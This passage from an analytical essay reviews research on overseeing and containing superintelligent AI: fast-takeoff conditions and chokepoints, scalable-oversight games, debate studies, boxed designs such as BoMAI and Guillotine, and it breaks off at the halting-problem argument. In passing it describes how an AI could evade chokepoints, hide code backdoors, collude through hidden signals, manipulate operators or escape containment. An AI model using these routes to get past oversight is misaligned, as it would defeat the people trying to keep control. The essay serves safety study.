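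It also describes a single moment, whereas critics of containment worry that intelligence will produce control over time, for example by finding a flaw in a lock or persuading a guard. Luuk deals with this separately. He lists six conditions, T1 to T6, for what he calls a fast takeoff, in which a superintelligent agent gains catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. Someone creates a superintelligent agent.
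2. The agent either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or still lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into control over something that can do catastrophic harm.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to carry the catastrophe out.
6. It quickly uses that ability for catastrophic ends.

If the agent can meet every condition, a fast catastrophe follows. People can prevent this by blocking any one condition, although slower or accidental catastrophes would remain possible.

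Luuk thinks institutions have the most influence over how fast the agent learns and gains control. Learning about the physical world requires experiments, which take time. Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein but could not have produced relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that led to it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A new drug needs synthesis, toxicity tests and years of trials, no matter who invents it.

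Gaining control takes time if the agent has to pass through chokepoints, which are steps that require authorisation from outside the system. For example, a bank might require two officers in different departments, each with a separate physical key, to approve a large transfer, so an agent that fools only one of them cannot make the transfer.

### How much faster a more intelligent agent would be

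Luuk also tries to calculate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. He imagines an agent facing a pool of untested hypotheses. With probability b it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the pool is productive, meaning that a test would add to the agent's abilities, then its chance of a productive pick is b + (1 − b)r. Comparing two agents gives:

M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r]

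Here b1 is the more intelligent agent's probability of picking the best hypothesis, b2 is the less intelligent agent's, and r is the productive share of the pool. M is how many times longer the less intelligent agent waits, on average, for its next productive pick.

If b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the more intelligent agent picks productively with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the other with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. M is then 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If half the pool is productive (r = 0.5), M falls to about 1.7, because random picks often succeed. If almost nothing in the pool is productive, M approaches b1 / b2, which is 9, and it cannot exceed that ratio however hard the problem is.

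The ceiling depends entirely on the scores, though. It is 100 when b2 = 0.009 and 1,000 when b2 = 0.0009. Nobody has measured b for human scientists or for any AI system, so a regulator cannot use the formula to determine whether to expect an agent nine times or a thousand times faster than people.

Luuk then simulated how long agents at five levels of intelligence take to make every gain they can by testing hypotheses. Each run has 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others, plus some duds that never help. The agent starts with 10% or 70% of the real hypotheses already confirmed. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two of the scenarios, ten hypotheses that many others depend on are chokepoints, which take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical case. He ran each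 level of intelligence through each of six scenarios 100 times, for 3,000 runs in total.

| Scenario | Known at the start | Duds per real hypothesis | Time, regular agent (b = 0.1) | Time, superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
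| Digital with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence helps little when there are no duds to avoid, but when there are many, the superintelligent agent is far ahead, mostly because the regular agent wastes time on them. Chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's lead in the digital domain from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that chokepoints disproportionately slow superintelligent agents, because these agents otherwise waste little time.

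Chokepoints slow the superintelligent agent more in relative terms, since it takes 4.9 times as long with them and the regular agent takes only 1.6 times as long. But they add more time for the regular agent, about 56 units compared with 41. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finishes in 51.5 units, while the regular agent without them needs 90.3. A government that imposed these chokepoints would therefore still face an agent faster than a regular agent without restrictions.

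The same numbers could support limiting intelligence instead. Replacing the superintelligent agent with a regular one raises the digital time from 10.5 to 90.3, a longer delay than the chokepoints cause. Luuk raises this objection and answers that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improved itself in a fast takeoff, and that in a slow one, limits on control and knowledge would also have time to work. A less intelligent agent would also be less useful and could still do harm with known procedures and enough power. But his reply does not cover a decision never to build the more intelligent agent, which is what supporters of a pause want.

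### What the simulation assumes about tests and gates

Intelligence never shortens a test in this simulation. The ideal agent, which always picks the best available hypothesis, needs 902 units in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one, but Luuk had already set physical tests to take 100 times as long. In an appendix, he calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". He argues that a new experimental method would itself need testing.

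However, an agent may be able to reduce the work of all its later tests by developing a better method first. Ten tests at 100 units each take 1,000 units. If the agent first uses 200 units to develop a method that cuts each test to 10 units, the total falls to 300. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

He also reports that all the agents end up with roughly the same abilities, having confirmed between 9 and 12 hypotheses on average, so intelligence changes only how soon an agent reaches them. No agent thinks of a hypothesis that the others could not, though much of what people fear from superintelligence is that it would.

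The chokepoints rest on similarly strong assumptions. They delay an agent but never refuse it, and no agent gets around them. Real chokepoints could be stronger, because an official can refuse a request, or weaker, because an agent might evade them. If the superintelligent agent evaded every digital chokepoint while the regular agent obeyed them all, their times would be 10.5 and 146, a lead of 13.9 times. That is larger than the lead without any chokepoints, so chokepoints that delay only the less able agent would widen the gap.

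A gate that always opens after a fixed delay also requires no judgement from anyone, so the simulation tests waiting periods. A delay helps only if people learn something during it. If nobody can tell whether the agent's request is safe, they will know no more about it after the delay, though they will have had time to notice a problem elsewhere.

Luuk concedes most about purely digital domains. Experiments there run in parallel and at computer speed, so an agent could learn and gain control very quickly. He accepts that his measures cannot stop an agent that gets past the safeguards before anyone responds and then acts as soon as it has control. His examples are financial transfers at machine speed and stolen or misused credentials that let an agent reconfigure cloud computers. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance with keys that people have to turn by hand. He acknowledges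 that companies will resist this because they sell agents that can do many things without waiting.

An even more serious objection is that every complex system has some flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk agrees that if this is true, safety through control is futile and only alignment remains. But he denies that superintelligence alone makes it true. The agent would also need enough information and access to exploit the flaw, and enough time before people responded, all of which depend on how the particular system is built. I think his logic is right, but his case then depends on how well real boundaries hold, which neither his formula nor his simulation can show.

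### Checking decisions instead of every action

Someone has to decide when a gate should block an AI's work. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that people stop trying to read every change an AI programming agent makes and instead check the decisions behind the changes, which are fewer, shorter and more stable. The proposal applies whenever an agent's work exceeds what a project's engineers could produce, or could verify in the time they have, so it can cover a fast agent of ordinary skill.

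He starts from the fact that code does not record everything a project has decided. It may not show why a team rejected some approach, or which unit another team expects a number to be in. Agents that rely on outdated records can produce good code for the wrong purpose. His model of how many such changes slip past human reviewers is:

escapes = n × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − pd)

Agents make n changes a day, and each change relies on k recorded facts. Each fact has probability s of being out of date. Reviewers read a share p of the changes, and when they read one that relies on an outdated fact, they notice the problem with probability d.

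In Gholinejad's illustration, each change relies on five facts (k = 5), each fact has a 5% chance of being outdated (s = 0.05), and reviewers catch 80% of the affected changes they read (d = 0.8). About 22.6% of changes therefore rely on at least one outdated fact. If reviewers can read 100 changes a day and agents make 100, about 4.5 affected changes go undetected. When agents make 1,000, reviewers can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 affected changes go undetected. That is 46 times as many for ten times the output, even though the agents have become no worse. At 1,000 changes a day, an automatic check that examined every change and caught 90% of the problems would miss about 23.

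In an example he invents, a team decides not to store prices on customers' devices and records why. Months later, it asks an agent to make the shop faster, and the agent does so by storing prices on those devices. The code is fast, passes its tests and comes with a good argument. An automatic check against the team's records finds the contradiction, and a person decides whether the old reason still applies. That person needs to know whether customers should ever see an out-of-date price, which is much easier than understanding the code.

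Gholinejad also argues, in what he labels as opinion, that authority need not follow capability. An agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the project's owners answer for the costs and obligations, so the decision remains theirs. The principle is attractive, and medicine already follows it when a patient refuses an operation that the surgeon recommends. But it only establishes who is entitled to decide, and the patient still relies on the surgeon for an honest account of the risks. An owner who relies on an AI for that account may end up like the official described earlier, who follows an AI's advice every time.

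The comparison with the records can also fail. The chip owner's rule against hidden flaws is short and stable, but someone still has to inspect the chip. Gholinejad's method works best when a breach is easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In his released software, the agent carries out the review itself, so the quality of the check depends on the system being checked. He proposes testing whether the gates still catch contradictions when a more capable agent argues persuasively for its change, and accepts that his claim fails if they catch fewer as agents improve. He has not yet measured any benefit from the software, and its own development history contains no decision records.

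Written records also don't always stay accurate. In October 2026, Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public code repositories. Nearly half had files that brief AI agents on the project. Among the files that named any file paths, the median share of paths that did not exist was 22%, or 9.5% under a stricter definition of a path. A missing path does not prove that an instruction is wrong, but people who govern by a short list of decisions have to keep the list up to date.

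Requiring a person to approve everything important also slows decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a second AI system learn what the responsible person would have refused, then refuse or narrow such actions at machine speed. Only the person could approve an action. Automating only the refusals makes sense because a wrong approval could do far more harm than a wrong refusal, which usually just causes delay. However, the second AI would need oversight too. Approvals would also still wait for a human, as in Aguirre's story of the slow chief executive, and companies would be tempted to automate those as well.

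### Whether weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones

Researchers call the problem of how weaker supervisors, human or machine, can supervise more capable systems scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the size of the capability gap. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

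| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues took the models' general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability.

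The success rates in the table are estimates, based on those lines, for overseeing a system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard. They already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

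Nesting helps only up to a point. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players have equal general ability, and the final Houdini is 800 points more able than the first Guard. Skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. A direct check leaves the Guard 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. Two steps make each contest even, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. With four steps, each Guard has a 76% chance, and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight steps, the overall chance falls to 27% because the Guards must win more contests. If the game did not favour the Guard, extra steps would lower the chance of success.

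Oversight may also have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life", the time until the chance that people have permanently lost control reaches 50%. If each round of oversight carries a 10% chance of permanent loss, the half-life is log(0.5) / log(0.9), or about 6.6 rounds. At 1% it is about 69 rounds. Having fewer rounds therefore lowers the total risk, as does improving each check.

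The games give some grounds for optimism. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability made models better Guards but barely better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdinis more, but mainly because more capable models produced working backdoors more often, and they were no better at hiding them. If people can choose tasks that favour the overseer, the size of the ability gap matters less.

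It is hard to know how far these results extend to a real superintelligence. The models were told to deceive or escape, and playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping. People would often have spotted the backdoors immediately. The experiments tested single steps, not whole chains in which one mistake could affect later checks. I trust the percentages less than the finding that success depends heavily on the task.

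*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is one of several 2026 studies of debate with newer models. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the judges scored roughly 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone. The critic made no clear difference in the other two.

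The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings cannot separate the effects of these conditions from general differences in capability. The researchers also used only questions with answers a computer could mark right or wrong, and they let the models argue for what they believed. Overseers of a deceptive system would need a critic that was both very capable and honest, but whether a very capable system is honest is close to what they would be trying to establish.

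*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by assigning one debater the false side. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's votes, with extra weight for some, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

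These are real gains, but each judge chose between only two answers. After a debate, individuals still got more than four in ten wrong, which would be a poor basis for approving a dangerous experiment. The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate may help people oversee AI but that fully automated supervision is more doubtful.

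Debate may not be the best format either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which stronger models work through their disagreements together before a weaker model judges. The method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. This is encouraging if the models are honest, but asking them to cooperate seems unwise if they are trying to mislead the judge.

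Another approach tries to make the judge's general ability matter less. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks. Each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, and the calculation also includes the chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. If these chances are 20% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 25% of the time and five independent checks at most 0.25^5 of the time, or about once in a thousand. That would be enough for many purposes even if the AI were far more intelligent than the person.

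Such checks are hard to find. They exist for mathematical proofs but not for long-term economic plans. They must also be independent, because extra checks add little when they all fail on the same decisions, as the earlier example of the three safeguards showed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that actually takes place, because companies may have good methods but skip checks that take time or money. AI assistants could therefore make people much better at checking research even as the amount of unchecked research grows.

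### How far the comparison with human experts goes

A hospital board can govern surgeons although none of its members can perform surgery. It sees how many patients die, hears complaints, and can ask another surgeon to review a case. It can also suspend a surgeon, who needs the salary and the licence. A court gets similar help when each side calls its own expert. A judge who knows no chemistry can still learn a good deal from one chemist who has reason to expose another's mistakes.

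The comparison to a surgeon supervised by a board works well for an AI system that is far better than people in one field and ordinary in others. The surgeon's superiority is largely limited to surgery. Board members may be better at negotiating, noticing a lie or reading the accounts, so the surgeon cannot easily outmanoeuvre them. A superintelligence would be better than the board at all of these, and perhaps at drafting the rules the board uses to supervise it.

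Rival experts are also harder to find when a system far exceeds every human, because only another AI could give a second opinion. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments used the same model on both sides. Two copies of a model may share blind spots, and they may have less reason to expose each other than two chemists working for opposing clients. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites evidence that AI agents can collude through hidden signals, and suggests that the supervising AI run on a different model than the AI it supervises. That should reduce the risk, though models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same material.

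Legislatures govern experts through general rules, budgets and regulators, but these methods already work less well for AI agents that are not superhuman. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each human party's responsibilities are clear. All three assumptions are harder to sustain for an agent that plans, uses outside tools and adapts as it works. Regulators also check systems only periodically, and governments struggle to pay for enough technical expertise. A more intelligent legislature would still have these problems unless it also monitored agents more often and employed more people who understood them.

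Anthropic's experiments with an office vending machine, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, illustrate both sides of the argument on a small scale. The company's model Claude ran the machine at a loss in the first trial. An improved version, with a second AI as "CEO", did much better in the company's own offices. The system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Nobody needed to understand Claude's reasoning to see that the money had gone, but the owners discovered only after the move that the setup that worked in one office did not work in another.

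Institutions have mostly learned to govern experts from mistakes that left them able to change the rules afterwards. A shop can learn this way, and so can a hospital that dismisses a bad surgeon and compensates the patients. Institutions could learn to govern an AI system the same way as long as its failures stayed small and people kept control of its servers, money and access. If the first serious mistake could end that control, they would need to set the right limits before they knew how the system behaved.

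## What isolation cuts off and what it must leave open

Containment lets people set strict limits before they know how a system behaves, and loosen them as they learn. The idea long predates capable AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data without letting it leak the data.

### From confined programs to question-answering systems

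Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, imagined a customer who uses someone else's program. The program could harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence of bad work, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

The simplest solution is total isolation, where the program cannot call any other program. Lampson judged this impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups: shared storage that other programs can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are side effects not intended to carry information. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel would take too many resources, the customer could limit its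 capacity. A bill in a suitably restricted form, for example, might carry only a few bits or tens of bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Lampson placed no limit on what the program could tell the customer, since the customer already owned the data. With a superintelligent system, the person who receives the answers is among those at risk. AI containment therefore has to deal with the channel to the user, which Lampson deliberately left open.

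The philosopher David Chalmers applied the idea to superintelligence. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, describes his proposal to develop AI inside simulated worlds that people create and monitor. He thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to AI far beyond human ability. A "leakproof" singularity would be runaway growth in intelligence that stayed entirely inside such a world.

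Chalmers concluded in 2010 that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless, because people get nothing from a simulated world unless they observe it, and observing it lets information out. He also wanted to stop information from getting in, because a system that understood people could work out how to persuade them to release it. He said people should not talk to the system or give it human texts, and should leave as few clues as possible that anyone designed its world. Even then, he thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He was more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems, which people could study first and then release in stages, starting with limited communication.

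Developers of today's language models break Chalmers's rule about inputs by training them on enormous amounts of human writing. His pessimism also depends on someone being able to let the system out. In role-plays that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, some people playing the guard agreed to release a person playing the AI, so human gatekeepers can fail. A facility could make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a release, or by having no connection that anyone inside could open.

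In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a narrower design that acts on the world only by answering questions. They call it an Oracle AI, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to Bostrom. They expect an oracle to be safer than an AI that can act freely, but still dangerous. It might manipulate its questioners, and people might come to depend on its answers. It could also have reasons to seek more freedom, since more computing power would help it answer questions and control over the questions would let it choose easy ones.

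Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because similar oracles could share blind spots, like the debating copies of one model described earlier.

### Four places to set a limit

A containment plan can restrict a system's physical access, its inputs, its outputs or the use that people make of the outputs. For the chip-designing model, the four limits might look like this:

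| Limit | Rule for the chip model | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Its machines have no outside connection, and few people may enter the room | Whatever those people learn and repeat |
| Inputs | It receives manufacturing data but nothing about the staff | Whatever the task itself reveals |
| Outputs | It may return only a design in a fixed format | The effects of any design it chooses |
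| Use of outputs | No factory receives a design before an independent laboratory tests it | The effects of any design that passes |

Restricting inputs is hard because questions carry information. A request for a chip that withstands radiation suggests that the customer builds satellites or reactors. A model that knows less about its users may be less able to manipulate them, but it may also be less helpful. For example, it cannot design a chip for a factory if it knows nothing about the factory's machines.

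Limits on how people use an isolated AI's answers are the only limits that still apply after an answer has left isolation, but they depend most on people's judgement. The owner could isolate the AI very well and still put a bad chip into every hospital by approving the AI's design too quickly.

### Why a useful system still has influence

The difficulty that Chalmers identified applies to any contained system, simulated or not. It can be set out in five steps:

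1. People can use or study a system only if some information about its behaviour reaches them.
2. Information is useful to them only if it could change what they believe or do.
3. What they do affects the world outside the container.
4. The system's behaviour helps to determine what information reaches them.
5. So a system that people use or study has some influence outside its container.

Premise 1 also covers researchers who only watch the system or examine its files, because they still receive information about it.

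An answer that confirms a plan is useful only because a different answer could have changed the plan, so such answers don't refute premise 2. Pure curiosity is a better counterexample, although a laboratory that learns something about one model will probably use it when building the next.

Premise 4 leaves people the most room to reduce the risk, because they can choose tasks whose results are easy to check. A system that must supply a checkable proof can choose which valid proof to offer, but it cannot prove a false statement. A system that recommends economic policy has much more freedom to mislead ministers through its choice of assumptions.

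A system's influence is not necessarily harmful, and a narrow influence that people can examine is much better than an open connection to the internet. But containment cannot let people benefit from a system's work while protecting them from every effect of it.

### What a 20-bit answer limits

One way to narrow a system's influence is to limit the length of its answers. Suppose a drug company has a numbered list of 1,048,576 compounds and asks a contained system which one to develop. The system replies with 20 bits, which have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible values, one for each compound. The reply can therefore pick out any compound on the list but can convey nothing else.

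Now suppose that ten of the compounds cause a serious illness years later, and that the company's trials would miss it. If the company chose a compound at random, the chance of choosing one of the ten would be 10 / 1,048,576, or about 1 in 105,000. A system that could identify the ten and aimed to do harm could choose one every time, and its answer would still be only 20 bits long.

The length of the answer does put a limit on how much worse a malicious choice can be than a random one. Let n be the number of bits and h the average chance of harm if people act on a message chosen at random from the 2^n possible messages. Even if the system always picks the worst message, then

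chance of harm ≤ 2^n × h

If h is 1 in 1,000, a one-bit answer carries at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of harm. With 20 bits, the formula's upper limit on that chance is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a chance below 1 in 1,000 with a 20-bit answer, the average message would have to carry a risk below about one in a billion.

Short answers are safer mainly because people can examine all the options beforehand. If a company let the system choose among eight compounds, the answer would be three bits long, and chemists could study each compound first. A 20-bit answer could pick out any of 1,048,576 compounds, and spending one minute on each would take 728 days without a break. But a system limited to a list of eight could never suggest a compound that people hadn't already thought of. And even a one-bit answer can be disastrous if the question is whether to start a war.

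A system that gives twenty 20-bit answers a day sends out 146,000 bits in a year, enough for roughly 3,000 words of plain English, so a strict limit on each answer needs a limit on the total as well. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. This rule would also make it harder for an AI to spread one plan across many answers, but it would make the AI much less useful for research that takes months.

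### A room that removes the reason to leave

These measures limit what a system can do outside its container. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead try to give the system no reason to affect the outside world.

They start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. People give high rewards when the agent does its task well. A sufficiently capable agent could do even better by taking control of the process that issues the rewards, and power over people would help it do so. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent for which this strategy would not pay. They call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and it works in sessions called episodes:

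1. A human operator enters a room that contains the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
2. The agent displays a piece of text. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and they repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.
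4. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its total reward in the current episode.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 at each one, for a total of 8. If the agent persuaded the operator to leave after four steps, it would get only 3.2. By the time the operator could do anything outside, the total would be final. The agent might know how to gain power in the outside world, but doing so would not increase the reward it is maximising.

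The agent also learns from a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses its actions in some episodes. It hands over an episode with probability

p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the information it expects to gain about the world and the mentor, and η is a constant that the designers choose. As the agent learns, it expects to gain less. Cohen and colleagues prove that p falls towards zero and that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suspect that it would do far better than any human, but they do not prove this.

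### What the theorem promises

The safety result is more difficult because the agent has to learn that events outside the room cannot affect its reward. It does this by comparing many possible models of the world with its past experience. Some models may fit that experience perfectly but wrongly predict that later events outside the room will change the reward the agent counts. An agent that relied on such a model might have a reason to influence the outside world.

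Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use and β is a number between 0 and 1. They expect a model that also tracks the outside world during an episode to need more cells. If it needs ten more and β is 0.5, its starting weight is multiplied by 0.5^10, or about one thousandth. If β is 0.1, the factor is one ten-billionth.

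They call a model "benign" if the rewards in it do not depend on anything that the agent's actions cause outside during that episode. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The room is sealed during each episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.
- The agent's list of possible models includes a correct model of the world, and its list of possible mentors includes the real one.
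- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world.

The assumption about the lists makes BoMAI impossible to build, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter still describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable" in the later journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They hope designers of practical systems can borrow its features, with fresh analysis to show that the features still work.

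There is little evidence for the assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs for ten simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, and found that larger tasks generally needed larger programs. But two walking tasks with descriptions of the same size used networks 400 and 1,600 units wide, so task size was not the only factor. The comparison also did not test what the proof requires, which is that a model of a room plus its surroundings needs more memory than a model of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues say they do not claim to have settled the matter.

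The theorem also sets no date by which the agent becomes safe. It guarantees only that the agent will almost certainly become safe eventually if β is small enough. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible, but a laboratory running the agent could not tell from the theorem whether the agent had become safe.

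Reducing β lowers the starting weight of the correct model as well as the dangerous ones. As the correct model's weight falls, the proven limit on the mentor's involvement loosens, so a safer setting could mean many more episodes with a human in charge.

The room is more realistic than the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass chamber for the operator inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers. If the pressure rises unexpectedly, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think a large company could afford one and that operating it would be much less dangerous than coal mining.

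### What happens after the operator leaves

Eventually the operator opens the door and leaves with the agent's answers. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that earn high rewards, so it will give correct answers only to the extent that the operator can recognise them as correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous. If a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, people can return better informed and ask the agent for the strongest argument against its next proposal.

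That works if people discover the mistake before it does much damage, but they might not if a chip has a rare hidden fault. An agent indifferent to the outside world has no reason to hide such a fault for its own sake, but it also has no reason to remove one that the operator will never notice.

Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the agent might threaten the operator to get a higher reward. They point out that it could carry out a threat only through the operator's later actions, so the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing. A rule against acting immediately on any answer would give operators some protection from threats and persuasive mistakes, but not enough against a mistake that remains convincing after months of study.

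### Stronger walls and wider permissions

More recent work on containment has concentrated on the machines. In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor for powerful AI models that might turn against their owners. A hypervisor is software that runs other systems inside it and controls their access to the computer's hardware. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, compares Guillotine to the containment structures at nuclear power plants. Guillotine would have no outside network connection, use hardware to enforce its limits, and include fail-safes.

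These aims suit an AI whose motives nobody knows, because Guillotine, unlike BoMAI, does not require the model to maximise a particular reward or hold particular beliefs about the outside world. But it depends on people finding the flaws in the hardware and software before the model does. Whether anyone could prove such a boundary perfect is a separate mathematical question.

The comparison with a nuclear plant is limited because a plant's electricity and radioactive material are different things, so it can send out one while containing the other. With an AI model, the useful product and the possible source of harm are both information. A good chip design and a sabotaged one can leave as the same kind of file, so isolation that lets the good one out may also let out the sabotaged one.

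People may also weaken a boundary themselves. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a system's effects depend on its permitted actions, users and safeguards as well as its abilities. Serious harm can begin when people misuse a system that is working as intended. People could also lose influence gradually by delegating more decisions, but the paper's account is that delegation alone does not cause this as long as people can still change the arrangement or replace the system. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a failed barrier only one step towards a catastrophe, since people may still be able to stop the harm from spreading.

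The owner of the chip model might at first let it only approve or reject engineers' designs. A few months later, because its judgements have been good, the owner lets it produce complete designs. Then it gets live factory data to help it correct manufacturing faults, and finally it sends designs straight to the factory because the engineers have become a bottleneck. The model never escapes, and an alarm for unauthorised connections never goes off, because managers have approved every step for a sensible reason. To catch and reverse the change, someone would have to track the model's total access, compare it with the original limits, and have the power to take some of it away.

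## Whether perfect containment is mathematically impossible

Some researchers argue that no container for an AI could be perfect, even if people never relaxed its limits, because no program can predict what every other program will do. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten and then stops. Others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to write a single program that always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program will finish on a given input.

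Running a program may not show whether it will ever finish, because one that is still going after a million steps might finish at the next step or never. Reading the code may not help either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that works through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose the program stops when it finds one. It will then finish only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample.

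To see why no perfect checker can exist, suppose that someone has written one, called H. A programmer could then write a program, G, that works like this:

1. G runs H on G's own code.
2. If H predicts that G will finish, G runs forever.
3. If H predicts that G will run forever, G stops.

H is wrong about G either way. The proof shows only that no single method works for every program, so people can still know that the countdown finishes.

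### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI. They use two definitions:

- A *superintelligent machine* runs a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and can act on the world according to its output, R(D). R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory.
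- The machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

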